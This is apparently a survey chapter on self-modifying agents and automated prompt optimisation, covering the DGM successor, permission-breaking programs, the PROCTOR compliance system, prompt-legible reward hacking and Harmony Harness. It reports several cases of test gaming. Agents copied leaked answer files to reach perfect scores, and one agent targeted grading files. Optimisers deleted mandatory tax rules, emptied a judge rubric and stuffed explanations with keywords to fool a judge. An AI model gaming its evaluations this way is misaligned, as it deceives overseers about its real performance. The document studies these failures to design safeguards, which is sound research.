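The DGM's successor, published in March 2026, can edit more of itself. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that the original system decided what the agent should improve using a fixed prompt they had written for coding. The design also assumed that an agent that improves at its task also improves at modifying itself. That is plausible when the task is coding, but an agent that gets better at writing poetry will not necessarily get better at editing its own program.

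A hyperagent combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. The initial meta agent receives little more than an instruction to modify any part of the code in a given folder. Everything else about how to improve, such as which results to record or compare, has to come from the search.

The results cover four kinds of task. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the median score over five runs rose from 0.084 to 0.267, a gain broadly similar to the original DGM's. Accuracy in predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers rose from 0 to 0.710, compared with 0.630 for an existing hand-designed reviewer. The starting score of 0 exaggerates the improvement, because the first agent failed to give its answers in the required format. A version of the DGM that the researchers adapted by hand reached 0.590, and the difference from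 0.710 was not statistically significant. The score for designing reward functions for a simulated robot rose from 0.060 to 0.372, slightly above the 0.348 of a standard reward function.

The fourth task, grading answers to olympiad-level mathematics problems, tested whether the search had improved its own method of improvement. The researchers took meta agents from earlier runs on the paper and robot tasks and let them write new grading agents for 50 rounds. The best grader reached a median accuracy of 0.630, while graders from the original meta agent stayed at 0. Transferring only the meta agent gave almost the same gain as transferring the whole hyperagent, so the benefit came from the improvement procedure. Part of the gain again came from correcting the answer format. When the search started with a grader that already worked, it raised accuracy on the full benchmark from 0.561 to 0.601.

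Some of the meta agents' inventions resemble safeguards, such as a memory of past results and a test for lopsided predictions. In one case, the agent was accepting 99 per cent of papers, with an accuracy of 49 per cent. After the test flagged this and the meta agent revised the instructions, accuracy rose to 63 per cent. However, the test was a means of raising the score, and the search that added it could also have removed it.

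The fixed kernel contained the evaluator, the task data, the language model, the number of rounds and, in the main experiments, the selection program. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues fixed these parts for safety, to prevent candidates from gaming the evaluation, and to keep the runs comparable. Agents ran in containers with limited time, memory and computing power and no general access to outside networks. They could not see the final test tasks. Agents could still edit their logging code, as node 114 could, but the scores no longer depended on it and came instead from software tests, human decisions and a physics simulator. The researchers warn that a search can still game the tasks used to guide it.

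The Darwin Gödel Machine paper favours making future systems more open to self-modification. It argues that every real system has some fixed boundary, and that a fixed selection and evaluation procedure limits how far the system can improve. It proposes moving the boundary outwards in stages to include the selection program, the evaluator, the execution environment and eventually the hardware. The paper releases its logs for others to audit and calls for a broad discussion of how much trust and oversight such systems should have, because they may come to change faster than people can check them.

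The published logs are valuable because a similar record exposed node 114. The evidence for letting agents edit more of the system is weaker so far. In a separate trial, the researchers let agents rewrite the selection program. The average test score across paper review and robotics was 0.428 with random selection, 0.491 with selection that the agents could edit, and 0.532 with the researchers' fixed program. None of the differences was statistically significant, so keeping the selection program fixed did not measurably lower scores. Letting agents edit the evaluator would be riskier, because a candidate could then raise its score directly, without interfering with markers.

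### Why unsafe versions stay in use

A search can detect that a version is unsafe and still keep running it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, a separate team from the DGM's, studied how this happens. Their experiment with delegated permissions showed that old test scores can keep an unsafe program in use. They also examined cases in which the rules had not changed.

The optimiser's language model, instructions and editing method stayed the same while the programs evolved. Each program had to handle a stream of requests mixed with events such as a withdrawn permission. The four kinds of task covered access to user sessions, restrictions on where files could be written, approval for tool use, and user consent. In the consent tasks, asking the user cost 12 units and acting cost 1. The optimiser could lower the cost by reusing earlier answers, but its instructions required it to respect every rule.

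The test environment independently checked whether each action was allowed and kept its own record, so a program could not hide an unauthorised action by leaving it out of its output. A program also could not pass by refusing every request. The DGM's hallucination experiment had no such record.

In the main study, three smaller models, Devstral 2, GLM 4.7 Flash and Qwen3 Coder, edited programs that were correct at the start. They made two proposals in each of 12 rounds. For the first three rounds, candidates had to pass only half of the 24 tests. By the third round, the programs in the consent tasks cost about 71 per cent less, but only 15 per cent of them were free of unauthorised actions. Of the 61 changes from a safe program to an unsafe one, 60 lowered the cost. The incomplete tests allowed shortcuts, and the search selected them because they lowered the cost.

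From the fourth round, candidates had to pass all 24 tests, but 48 of the 72 consent programs were still unsafe at the end. This was mainly because the system kept the current program whenever that program and both proposals failed. In one history, an unsafe program from the third round stayed in use until the twelfth because every candidate, including that program, failed the full tests. It used 396 units instead of 1,584 and took 15 unauthorised actions across 24 separate hidden tests.

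This exposes a gap in the second condition of subordination. The veto on candidates must also apply to the version already in use. When no version passes, the system also needs something safe to run or permission to stop.

### Which recoveries worked

Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared several remedies, including the five below.

| Rule | Unsafe consent programs at the end, out of 72 | Fully correct programs at the end, all tasks, out of 288 | Average saving in running costs |
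|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the current program, full tests from round 4 | 48 | 193 | 60.9% |
| Edit the original program, full tests from round 4 | 7 | 269 | 47.9% |
| Block unauthorised actions as they occur | 0 | 253 | 47.9% |
| Return to an earlier program that passes the current tests | 0 | 288 | 43.5% |
| Full tests from round 1 | 0 | 288 | 43.4% |

Blocking unauthorised actions is a structural limit, like the online shop's payment card limit, so it protects the rule without ensuring that the agent remains useful. It prevented every violation, but 35 of the 288 final programs were still incorrect, for instance because they failed to complete work that was allowed. Full testing and returning to a valid earlier program protected the rule and kept the agent useful, but the saving was about 17 percentage points smaller than with the least careful method. Part of that larger saving came from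 programs that broke the rules, so an organisation that enforced them could not have achieved all of it.

The savings leave out the cost of testing. If each version handles only one batch of work before the next revision, the tests cost more than the programs save. With 100 batches per version, the total cost including tests was about 65 per cent of the original when the system could return to earlier programs, and 63 per cent with full tests from the start.

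Which program the models edited also affected recovery. The researchers took 42 programs that had already failed and gave the same three models six rounds to repair them, with the same tests and feedback in each case. At the end, 14 were still unsafe when the models edited the failed program, compared with one when they edited the original correct program. Qwen3 Coder accounted for most of this gap. With GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the optimiser, at most one of the 42 stayed unsafe under either method.

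Stronger optimisers still need a fallback. In another set of 66 histories, Sonnet always ended with a correct program but ran an unsafe one at some point in 39. GPT-5.6 Sol had no unsafe programs in its 66 histories, but in a different experiment, 22 of its 24 programs became unsafe when the researchers introduced new permission rules.

These figures come mostly from tasks that the researchers designed, which started with a correct program and had a reliable test environment. Failures were much rarer in the tasks about sessions and files than in those about consent. The researchers also tried airline and retail customer-service conversations in which a user withdrew permission before the agent's next step. In these, the agents proposed unauthorised changes in 63 of 672 cases before optimisation and 57 of 672 afterwards, so there was no sign that optimisation made the problem worse.

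### Old scores in existing systems

Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran their experiment with old scores on real search software, connecting their permission tasks to OpenEvolve, an open-source search system, and to the DGM's own functions for choosing parents, updating the archive and calculating scores. In one history with the DGM functions, selection by stored scores kept returning an unsafe program from round 3 until the experiment ended at round 100. When the researchers recalculated the scores, a correct program from round 13 replaced it before the optimiser had written any new code.

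Re-testing only the parent programs left 22 unsafe programs in use across 72 histories, because the system still chose what to run by its old scores. Re-testing programs before they ran left none unsafe on the main tests and two unsafe on new combinations of events. In another experiment, a new rule made every stored program invalid, including the original. Pausing prevented unauthorised actions while the optimiser worked on a repair, which took one round in 23 of 24 histories and two in the other.

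The researchers also examined how five existing systems handle a change of rules. The DGM functions contain no step that recalculates stored scores, and the researchers had to add one to OpenEvolve. STOP, which improves its own code-improvement program, tests new candidates but doesn't re-test its whole history. SICA chooses the next agent to edit from recorded results. The technical report on AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for discovering algorithms, doesn't specify how it handles a rule change. The researchers audited STOP and SICA by reading their code and did not run either system in full.

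The omission does little harm in benchmark research, where old scores remain valid because the tests stay the same, but it becomes dangerous when an organisation uses such a system under changing rules.

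## Prompt optimisation in legal compliance review

When a company uses a language model to review contracts, much of its policy is written in the prompt as instructions about which clauses to flag. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* is a field report on software that optimised such prompts in production over several months of 2026. Its author, Vansh Wahi, also wrote the comparison of training, sampling and prompt editing described earlier. He lists eleven ways the score guiding the search was misleading, then describes a redesigned system called PROCTOR.

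The optimisation ran for about fifty rounds in total across ten test suites. Seven suites covered compliance questions, such as whether a contract could make the company a joint employer of a supplier's staff. Two covered commercial contracts more generally, and one rated code quality.

For the compliance suites, human contract reviewers had recorded whether each clause broke a rule, which words were at fault, and why. The evaluator scored these separately. It compared the yes-or-no decisions directly, and a language model judged whether the agent's reason matched the reviewer's. For the words at fault, let A be the words the agent quoted and B the words the reviewer marked. The agent passed if

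|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| ≥ 0.5

An agent that quoted only the 18 relevant words of a 40-word passage would score 0.45 and fail, although human readers accepted such shortened quotations.

### How the tax rules disappeared

The most serious incident began with a bug in the program that turned the reviewers' feedback into correct answers for the tests:

1. The program looked for a particular piece of text in each record. If the text was missing, it labelled the clause compliant, even when the reviewer's own comment described a violation.
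2. One agreement lacked tax clauses that were mandatory in its jurisdiction. The program labelled it compliant.
3. The agent correctly flagged the missing clauses. The judge compared this answer with the label and scored it as a false alarm.
4. The optimiser treated the false alarm as a failure to fix, and removed the tax-compliance rules from the prompt.
5. The new prompt agreed better with the labels, so its score rose.

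Only the labelling program was faulty. The optimiser followed the score it was given and didn't tamper with the evaluator, unlike node 114 of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which in effect did so when it removed its markers. The wrong label would have lowered the agent's score by one mark in a one-off test, but in an optimisation loop it led the optimiser to remove a rule that the agent needed for every later contract with the same defect. Wahi describes one affected agreement in detail but gives no count of the wrong labels.

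### Other improvements that were not real

A separate loop tuned a language model that judged code on a scale from 1 to 5. In an early prototype, the optimiser replaced the judge's whole scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose without ratings, and the program reading its output filled in a 3 for every quality. The average distance from the reference ratings fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the acceptance gate promoted the emptied prompt.

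A constant guess can have a lower average error than a judge that reads the code. For example, if people rate two codebases 2 and 3, a judge that rates both 4 is off by 1.5 on average, while a constant guess of 3 is off by 0.5.

In another case, the agents under test cheated. Early runs gave them file tools in folders that still contained results from previous evaluations, including the expected answers. Agents listed the folder, opened the result files and copied the text. On the suite for commercial contract analysis, they scored 100 per cent (47 out of 47). After Wahi removed the old results and the file tools, the score was 68.1 per cent. On six suites with the same problem, the reported score was always 100 per cent, while scores without the leaked answers ranged from 35.3 to 88.9 per cent.

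Some of that gap may have other causes, because the agents in the clean runs had no access to the tools or the answers. In one of these runs, the prompt still told the agent to open a reference file first, and four cases timed out while it kept trying. But the logs clearly show that agents copied answers. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it would output the exact string it had found.

The optimiser also exploited a weakness in the judge that compared reasons. The judge gave heavy weight to certain legal keywords, so the optimiser had the agent open every explanation with a standard passage full of them. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the agent's precision in finding defects stayed the same. Wahi attributes the whole gain to wording, but the same kind of judge had been failing some correct explanations for lacking a standard phrase, and the added passage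 may have let those through.

Wahi tried to fix this for the code ratings by improving the judge. Four rounds of clearer definitions, score limits for known defects and extra verification steps never raised exact agreement with the reference ratings above its starting level of 46.3 per cent, and after the fourth round it was 42.6 per cent (23 of 54 codebases). He then made the judge write its reasons before its score, with the rubric unchanged, and agreement rose to 51.9 per cent (28 of 54). The gain is modest and comes from single runs, and a language model had supplied 39 of the 54 reference ratings. Still, this is another case in which a structural limit did more than written instructions.

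Some independent evidence suggests that an optimiser follows whatever score it receives. In controlled tests, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (*Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, 2026) found that the choice of metric alone could determine whether the optimised prompt became less safe.

### Separate roles in PROCTOR

Wahi concluded that a language model could advise the search but should not make the final decision. PROCTOR therefore splits the work among four roles. A Critic reads the failed training cases and diagnoses the cause, but may not suggest new wording. An Optimiser uses that diagnosis to draft a small change to the prompt. A Teacher grades the draft on whether it generalises, keeps the prompt's structure, is concise, and gives instructions the agent can carry out. The Orchestrator, a coordinating agent and the only one of the four with tools, runs the tests and applies accepted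 changes.

Let S be the current prompt and p a proposed change. M(p) is 1 if the change passes every mechanical check and 0 if it fails any of them. T(p) is 1 if the Teacher approves. The Orchestrator applies the change only if

M(p) ∧ T(p) = 1

which means that both must be 1. It then runs the training cases again and keeps the change only if the pass rate R has not fallen:

R(S ⊕ p) ≥ R(S)

Here S ⊕ p is the prompt with the change included.

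In PROCTOR, the Teacher's approval cannot override a mechanical rejection. The Teacher reads text that another language model wrote to win its approval, so if that approval could overturn a mechanical rejection, an optimiser that learned to persuade the Teacher would get past both checks. This rule means the Teacher can only make the gate stricter, though it may mistakenly reject a good change.

The Optimiser may still learn to get drafts past the Teacher without improving them. After a rejection it receives the reasons and can try again, up to three times, with the earlier objections still available. Wahi admits that a draft that passes at the third attempt may be better, or may only suit this Teacher better. The roles are also not fully separated, because the Orchestrator both measures the pass rate and applies the changes.

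### The five layers

PROCTOR has five layers of protection. The innermost is a sandbox for the agent under test, which has no file tools and works in a space cleared of old results, so it cannot find an answer key. The next layer restricts the Critic, the Optimiser and the Teacher. The Orchestrator gives them only training cases, as text, and they start each round with no memory of the last.

The mechanical checks form the third layer. They reject a change that adds more than one example or edits more than two instructions (five if the Critic has called for a restructuring). They also reject new text that tells the agent to read files, browse or run commands. The program then applies the change provisionally and rejects it if the prompt no longer parses, or if its declared output format or task definition has changed.

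The fourth layer is a held-out set, which the Orchestrator chooses once at the start. After each round, the Orchestrator extracts only the overall pass rate on these cases. If the training score rises and the held-out score doesn't, it records a warning, but the change stays. Suites with fewer than 20 cases, including all seven compliance suites, have no held-out set.

The largest suite had 100 cases, 19 of them held out. One optimisation run raised the training score by 11.1 percentage points and the held-out score by 10.5. Wahi says this is the only result for which he would defend a claim that the improvement generalises. The gains amount to nine more passes in training and two more in the held-out set, which is weak support for that claim.

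The last layer came from a badly written test case that required the agent to flag a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal compliance violation. Nobody reading the contract honestly would give that answer, but the agents with access to old results passed the case, which revealed the copying. Wahi now plants one such case, called a canary, in each suite. A perfect score triggers an audit before anyone relies on the result.

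A canary, which is a deliberately wrong label, can reveal a leak that nobody has thought of, unlike a list of forbidden phrases. But it might not catch an agent that copied only some of the answers, and an agent that recognised the canary could deliberately avoid matching it. If the Critic sees the canary among the failed training cases, the optimiser may also try to teach the agent to flag full stops, so the Orchestrator would need to withhold the canary from the Critic.

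The checks add little computation. In the run with 100 cases, the Critic, Optimiser and Teacher together used about 15,000 tokens, compared with about 45 million for running the tests. The mechanical checks take almost no computation, so it makes sense to run them first.

### The 13 interventions

Over the fifty or so rounds, the automatic gates logged 13 rejections and reversions.

| Category | Events | What happened |
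|---|---|---|
| Lower score after the change | 6 | The pass rate fell, in one case from 88.9 to 33.3 per cent |
| Tool instruction | 3 | The new text told the agent to read files or run commands |
| Too many examples | 2 | The change exceeded the limit on new examples |
| Placeholder | 1 | The optimiser emptied the judge's rubric |
| Canary | 1 | An agent passed the unpassable case by reading old results |

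Wahi counts each of these as a corrupted or worse prompt that the gates kept out, but his own account supports a smaller number. Elsewhere he writes that the gate promoted the emptied rubric and that only a human audit caught it, so it is hard to count as a success for automatic checks. The two rejections for too many examples happened because the Optimiser's instructions allowed three new examples per change, while the mechanical check allowed one, and nobody had told the Optimiser about the stricter limit. The canary worked, but it appears to have caught the same accident that inspired the technique.

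The six changes that lowered the score had all passed the mechanical checks and been approved by the Teacher, which is good evidence that the Teacher cannot predict how a prompt will perform. They are weaker evidence for PROCTOR, because any search that keeps only changes that score at least as well would also have reversed them. The three tool instructions are the clearest cases where a mechanical check did something that a plain search might not have done.

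The evidence has other limits, most of which Wahi states himself. He is the sole author, the system is not public, every role used models from one family, and he ran most measurements only once. He leaves the comparison with an ordinary optimiser to a companion paper, so the field report does not show how often such an optimiser would have gone wrong on the same suites, or how many useful changes the gates blocked.

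Three of the eleven failure modes have no mechanical remedy. In one, the judge ranks harms wrongly. For example, when the agent flagged a contract's illegal 36-month initial term that renewed automatically, the judge failed it for not flagging a stray semicolon instead. In another, the judge fails correct explanations that lack the expected phrase. Wahi proposes a panel in which separate models collect facts, argue each side and decide, but he has not yet tested it.

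### Whether PROCTOR would have kept the tax rules

PROCTOR's checks protect the form of the prompt and the integrity of the score. Deleting the tax rules damaged neither, so that change is worth tracing through the gate.

The deletion would probably have passed the mechanical checks. Removing a few rules could easily stay within the limit of two edits, and it adds no examples. The scan for tool instructions covers only added text. The prompt would still parse and ask for the same output. The check on the task definition would help only if the tax rules were written there.

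The Teacher might have flagged the deletion. It checks whether new rules rest on something true of the field, such as a published standard, or only on the test cases, and applying the same check to deletions could have identified the tax rules as genuine law. However, it grades each change against the failures the change is meant to fix, and here the wrong label had caused a correct answer to be counted among those failures. It also rewards conciseness, which a deletion improves.

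Re-measurement would have used the same wrong label, so deleting the rules would have turned a fail into a pass and raised R. If the suite had contained enough correctly labelled agreements with missing tax clauses, the pass rate would have dropped and the Orchestrator would have reversed the change. Without such cases, even a deletion that fixed nothing would be kept, because the Orchestrator reverses a change only if the score falls. A held-out set would come from the same labelling program, and neither the sandbox nor the canary would detect a wrong label.

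So nothing in PROCTOR would reliably have stopped it. PROCTOR does well on one of the four conditions of subordination, keeping the check away from the optimiser. But the compliance rules are inside the edit surface, no veto refers to them, and the loop can apply an accepted change without a person's approval.

The company could narrow the gap without much difficulty by keeping its mandatory rules in a locked section that the Orchestrator adds to the prompt after each edit. It could instead use an automatic check to hold any change that removes a listed rule until a lawyer approves it. Either way, someone would have to decide which rules are mandatory. Comparing each label with the reviewer's comment might also have caught the original bug, and catching it would have improved the score as well as protecting the rules.

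Wahi reports that the optimiser sometimes added rules to the prompt that contained real domain policy, with specific thresholds and prohibitions. The same numerical limit can come from a professional standard or be derived by the optimiser from three failed cases above a certain number. PROCTOR leaves it to the Teacher to tell these apart. A person could do so more reliably if each new rule had to name the standard it came from.

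### What a person can learn by reading the prompt

A human audit caught the emptied rubric because the auditors could read the prompt. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) tested more systematically whether reading an optimised prompt reveals the tricks a model learns from it. A small language model performed the tasks. A stronger model (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5) read the small model's answers and scores and rewrote its prompt, using a search method called GEPA. For comparison, the researchers trained the small model's weights by reinforcement learning on the same scores and looked for signs of the trick in its written reasoning.

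They built three tasks in which the proxy reward deliberately differed from the true reward, and measured both.

| Task | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU: multiple-choice questions, half with a hint at a wrong answer | The hinted answer where there is a hint, otherwise the correct one | Always the correct answer |
| Targeted Sycophancy: simulated users ask about delusional ideas | Agreement with users who trust AI uncritically, a sensible reply to sceptics | A sensible reply to everyone |
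| Word Chain: link two words through common phrases, then criticise the answer | A judge's score for the whole response, so admitted flaws can cost points | Average of the score without commentary and a score for real self-criticism |

The prompts that caused frequent hacking usually described it plainly. One quiz prompt, short enough to read in under a minute, told the model to look for an answer tag in the question's metadata and use the letter inside. With this prompt, the model gave the wrong hinted answer to 98 per cent of the hinted questions. Its proxy reward was 0.89 out of 1 and its true reward was 0.39. When models were trained by reinforcement learning instead, their tricks appeared less consistently in their reasoning.

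The researchers ran the prompt search under four conditions, however, and in three of them it is not very surprising that hacks appeared in the prompt, because the optimiser was told to write down any strategy that raised the reward, even if it was a hack. The researchers added this instruction because the optimisers seemed reluctant to propose hacks. Two of the three conditions also supplied example answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning, and one of those included the model's reasoning.

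The remaining condition, without the suggestion, is closer to how a company would run a search. On the quiz, leaving out the suggestion made almost no difference to how clearly the prompts described the hack. On each of the other two tasks, only one run without the suggestion reached a hacking rate above 60 per cent. In the Word Chain run that did, a language model acting as monitor found the trick stated in the prompts for 32 per cent of the hacked answers, compared with 93 per cent for prompts from searches with the suggestion and 1 per cent for the reasoning of comparable trained models. Reading the prompts was still a better way to find the trick than reading a trained model's reasoning, but it missed most of the hacking in that run.

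*Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, an earlier post about the same project, argues that a person can feasibly inspect the result because each search produces a single prompt. The paper offers limited direct evidence from two people who checked a sample of 15 sycophancy prompts against the monitor's definition of the hack. Both found it in 11 prompts. The monitor found it in 8, missing prompts that made agreement depend on the topic or tone of the user's belief. However, these readers knew what trick to look for, and a company's reviewer often wouldn't.

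Knowing the specific hack also helped in repairing the prompts. Biddulph and Carroll had a language model delete the hacking instructions and keep the rest. In Word Chain, this lowered the hacking rate from 47 to 25 per cent when the editing model had a description of the hack, but only to 43 per cent when it had a general definition of reward hacking. With the general definition, the model left in instructions not to include criticism, because it hadn't been told that every user asked for criticism. On the other two tasks, the general definition worked about as well as the specific description. A reviewer of contract prompts would similarly need to know what the company's lawyers expect from the agent, as well as what the prompt says.

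Some prompts encouraged hacking indirectly. One described the model as a logic engine that interacts with a grading script, and the model copied the script's answer more often. Another listed technical jargon to use, which led the model to support delusions with pseudoscience. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful reader could spot such passages. Shortening the prompts may help readers do this, since the two cut prompts to less than half their length while keeping the description of the hack and at least 95 per cent of the reward.

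The experiment used one small model and tricks simple enough to need no planning, so its results may not extend to more complicated exploits. It also dealt only with instructions that were present in the prompt. The deleted tax rules left no suspicious sentence behind, so a lawyer who read the new prompt in full could easily have approved it. The lawyer would probably have noticed the deletion in a comparison that showed which lines had been removed since the previous version.

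## Secure code generation: security as a fixed limit or as a second goal

The optimiser that deleted the tax rules was raising a single score, which did not measure whether the prompt still covered the law. A company could respond by preventing the optimiser from changing the rules. It could also measure what the rules protect and make that a second goal. Unlike a limit, a second goal would reward candidates for doing more than comply.

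*Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) compares treating security as a fixed limit with treating it as a second goal in a search for better coding agents. The researchers, from Google Cloud AI Research, Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind, wanted agents whose code works and resists attack. Their results favour treating security as a second goal, although they tested only one kind of limit.

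### Code that works and code that resists attack

Code can pass all its functional tests and still be insecure. For example, a function that reads image files may handle every ordinary image correctly but never check whether a file's stated size is correct. An attacker can then send a file with a false size that makes the program read memory it should not. Security researchers call an attack that demonstrates such a weakness a proof-of-concept exploit.

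SecRepoBench, the main benchmark in the study, uses real C and C++ projects. Each task hides a region of code, and the agent must fill it in without leaving a known vulnerability in place. The evaluator builds the project, runs its functional tests and tries the exploit, which the agent never sees while it works. A second benchmark, BaxBench, has the agent write complete web back ends and then runs attacks against them.

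Each harness gets three figures: the share of tasks on which its code works, the share on which the code resists the exploit, and the share on which it does both. The third cannot exceed the lower of the other two, and it can be much lower if the agent writes working code for some tasks and secure code for others.

Yu and colleagues divided 90 SecRepoBench tasks into three groups of 30. The search used the first group, and the other two were held out. The second group had the same kinds of crash as the first, and the third had kinds that did not appear in the search. They divided the BaxBench tasks into three groups of 28. The optimiser and the agent both used Gemini 3.6 Flash. The optimiser could edit the whole harness except a small interface that the evaluator needs.

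### Three rules for choosing a candidate

The penalty and constraint formulations described earlier apply here, with the share of secure code replacing the violation rate. F is a candidate's score for function, and S is its score for security.

- The weighted sum picks the candidate with the highest α·F + (1 − α)·S, where α is between 0 and 1.
- The threshold constraint picks the highest F among candidates with S ≥ t, where t is the minimum level.
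- The Tchebycheff rule, named after the mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev, picks the lowest value of max[ λ₁(F* − F), λ₂(S* − S) ]. Here F* and S* are the best scores that any candidate has reached so far on each measure, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that add up to 1.

The Tchebycheff rule thus scores a candidate only by its larger weighted shortfall. Suppose the online shop's search has produced three harnesses, the weights are equal, and the minimum security score is 60. The best scores so far are 80 for function and 78 for security.

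| Candidate | Function | Security | Weighted sum | Meets the minimum of 60 | Larger weighted shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 70 | Yes | 9 |
| B | 66 | 78 | 72 | Yes | 7 |
| C | 71 | 70 | 70.5 | Yes | 4.5 |

The threshold picks A, since all three candidates meet the minimum and A has the best function score. The weighted sum picks B, which has the highest total. The Tchebycheff rule picks C, because A is 18 points short of the best security score and B is 14 points short of the best function score, while C is at most 9 points short of the best on either score.

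B wins the weighted sum because its security score is 18 points above A's, which more than makes up for a function score 14 points lower. No choice of weights would make C win, because A beats C whenever function has a weight above about 0.53, and B beats C whenever it has a weight below about 0.62. A minimum security score of 70 would select C, but a minimum of 75 would select B.

Harmony Harness runs several Tchebycheff searches side by side, each with different weights and its own best harness so far. A new candidate can replace the best harness in up to two of them. At the end, it picks the candidate whose lower score is highest, which is again C in the example.

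### The matched comparison

Yu and colleagues then changed only the rule for keeping candidates. Every search started from the same harness, had the same budget and used the same two other components. One edits tools, skills and control logic separately, and stores each edit as either general or specific to the benchmark. The other plans a workflow for each task from the stored parts.

| Rule on SecRepoBench | Works | Resists the exploit | Both |
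|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 66.7% | 56.7% | 46.7% |
| Separate harness for each goal, combined afterwards | 60.0% | 60.0% | 53.3% |
| Hard constraint | 70.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Weighted sum | 70.0% | 73.3% | 70.0% |
| One goal per round, in turn | 70.0% | 76.7% | 70.0% |
| Tchebycheff | 76.7% | 93.3% | 76.7% |

These figures are averages of three runs on 30 tasks, so one task equals 3.3 points. The Tchebycheff search produced code that was both working and secure on five more tasks than the constrained search, and code that resisted the exploit on ten more. It beat the weighted sum in joint success by only two tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

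Yu and colleagues attribute the constraint's weak result to its threshold, which rejects code below it but gives no credit for extra security above it. A weighted sum does reward extra security, but it trades security for function whenever function is easier to improve. The Tchebycheff rule directs the search towards whichever goal is further behind.

The explanation is sound, but the experiment doesn't show what a well-chosen minimum security score could achieve. Yu and colleagues do not report the minimum they used. It was probably close to the starting harness's score, because that harness already scored 56.7 per cent for security and the constrained search ended at 60.0. A minimum of 80 per cent would have been much stricter, but the search would have begun with no permitted candidate and would have needed a way to choose among candidates that fell short.

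The other two components matter more than the Tchebycheff rule. Without them, the Tchebycheff search reached a joint success of 63.3 per cent, below the 70.0 per cent that the weighted sum reached with them. Yu and colleagues accept that their margin does not come from the rule by itself. The two goals also conflicted less than one might expect. In a run with the Tchebycheff rule alone, one harness had the best final score on both goals, so there was little need to trade one against the other.

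Under both the weighted sum and the Tchebycheff rule, joint success equals the share of code that worked, so all the working code was also secure. The Tchebycheff search resisted the exploit on six more tasks than the weighted sum, but the code didn't work on four of those six, so the extra security there is of little use. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026), which trains a model's weights for the same two goals, uses a measure that discounts security on defective code because developers are unlikely to adopt such code.

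That measure illustrates a general difficulty with adding a security term to a score. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) trained a code model on a weighted sum of function and security, but the security scanner reported no problems in the small evaluation, so the result cannot show whether the security term had any effect.

### How much security survived on unfamiliar tasks

The comparison of rules used only the 30 tasks that guided the search. Yu and colleagues tested complete systems on the held-out tasks as well. They ran Meta-Harness with three goals, and the Darwin Gödel Machine with function and security combined into one score. The table gives the change in security, in percentage points, compared with the harness before any search. "Unfamiliar" means the third group of tasks.

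| Search | SecRepoBench, search tasks | SecRepoBench, unfamiliar | BaxBench, search tasks | BaxBench, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness, function only | +3.3 | −3.4 | +3.6 | −7.1 |
| Meta-Harness, security only | +13.3 | +3.3 | +17.9 | +3.6 |
| Meta-Harness, both goals | +16.6 | +3.3 | +14.3 | +3.6 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, one combined score | +20.0 | 0.0 | +10.7 | +3.6 |
| Harmony Harness | +36.6 | +20.0 | +21.4 | +10.7 |

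Harmony Harness kept 55 per cent of its security gain on SecRepoBench and 50 per cent on BaxBench, while the others kept a third or less. On the unfamiliar SecRepoBench tasks, its code resisted the exploit 66.7 per cent of the time, up from 46.7 per cent before the search.

Optimising for function alone slightly improved security on the tasks used in the search but reduced it on unfamiliar ones. The loss was about one task in 30 on SecRepoBench and two in 28 on BaxBench, too few to establish the size of the effect. But security fell on both benchmarks, which fits the argument that a search does not protect qualities that its score leaves out. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same tendency across many kinds of agent.

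Candidates from the Darwin Gödel Machine show how a gain on the search tasks can disappear on other tasks. One assumed that every task involved the same memory-reading error, reached through the code that decodes text. Another included a list of fixes that only made sense for errors in writing to memory. These assumptions were right often enough on the search tasks for the candidates to survive, but were useless elsewhere. Harmony Harness has a step that looks for such assumptions and either replaces them with a general method or confines them to one benchmark.

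This step may explain much of the difference, so the table cannot show that the Tchebycheff rule transfers better than a weighted sum or a constraint. Showing this would require held-out results for each rule in the matched comparison.

Harmony Harness also did well on benchmarks it had not been tuned for. The harness tuned on SecRepoBench raised joint success on BaxBench from 42.9 to 57.1 per cent, and the one tuned on BaxBench raised it on SecRepoBench from 46.7 to 70.0 per cent. Meta-Harness scored below the starting harness in both tests. On CWEval, a set of 357 smaller coding tasks, the harness tuned on BaxBench produced code that resisted attack on 89.4 per cent of tasks, compared with 73.9 per cent for a single attempt with Claude Code's harness, but it produced working code less often (89.9 against 91.9 per cent). This is the largest sample in the study, but the two harnesses differ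 in many ways besides the search.

### A perfect score for insecure code

One variant of the search scored 100 per cent for both function and security on the 30 SecRepoBench search tasks. Its optimiser could read the evaluator's raw error messages, and the search kept any candidate whose function score did not fall. Yu and colleagues read the records of the winning harness's runs and found that the code it produced was not secure. The security test checks whether a known exploit fails, and code can stop one exploit without removing the weakness behind it.

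A threshold would not have caught this candidate, because a security score of 100 clears any minimum, and a security goal would have ranked it first. Both approaches depend on the evaluator, and here the optimiser had learned too much about it. Yu and colleagues conclude that every rule for keeping candidates, including their own, needs checking against held-out security tests. They therefore base their claims on the held-out results, which is another reason for caution about the matched comparison.

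In this variant, the optimiser could not access the grading files. When the researchers removed that protection in another test, the agent targeted the grading program, and every reported score was 100 per cent. As with other controls, the protection has to come from outside the harness.

### Qualities and permissions

The average security of generated code is a matter of degree. Code that resists attack on 93 per cent of tasks is better than code that does so on 73 per cent, and the shop would want the higher figure even if it had promised its customers only the lower one. There is also no obvious level at which to stop. New code has no ready-made list of exploits to test it against, so nobody can require every program to resist all of them. Steady pressure to improve is therefore useful here, and Yu and colleagues' objection to thresholds is a good one.

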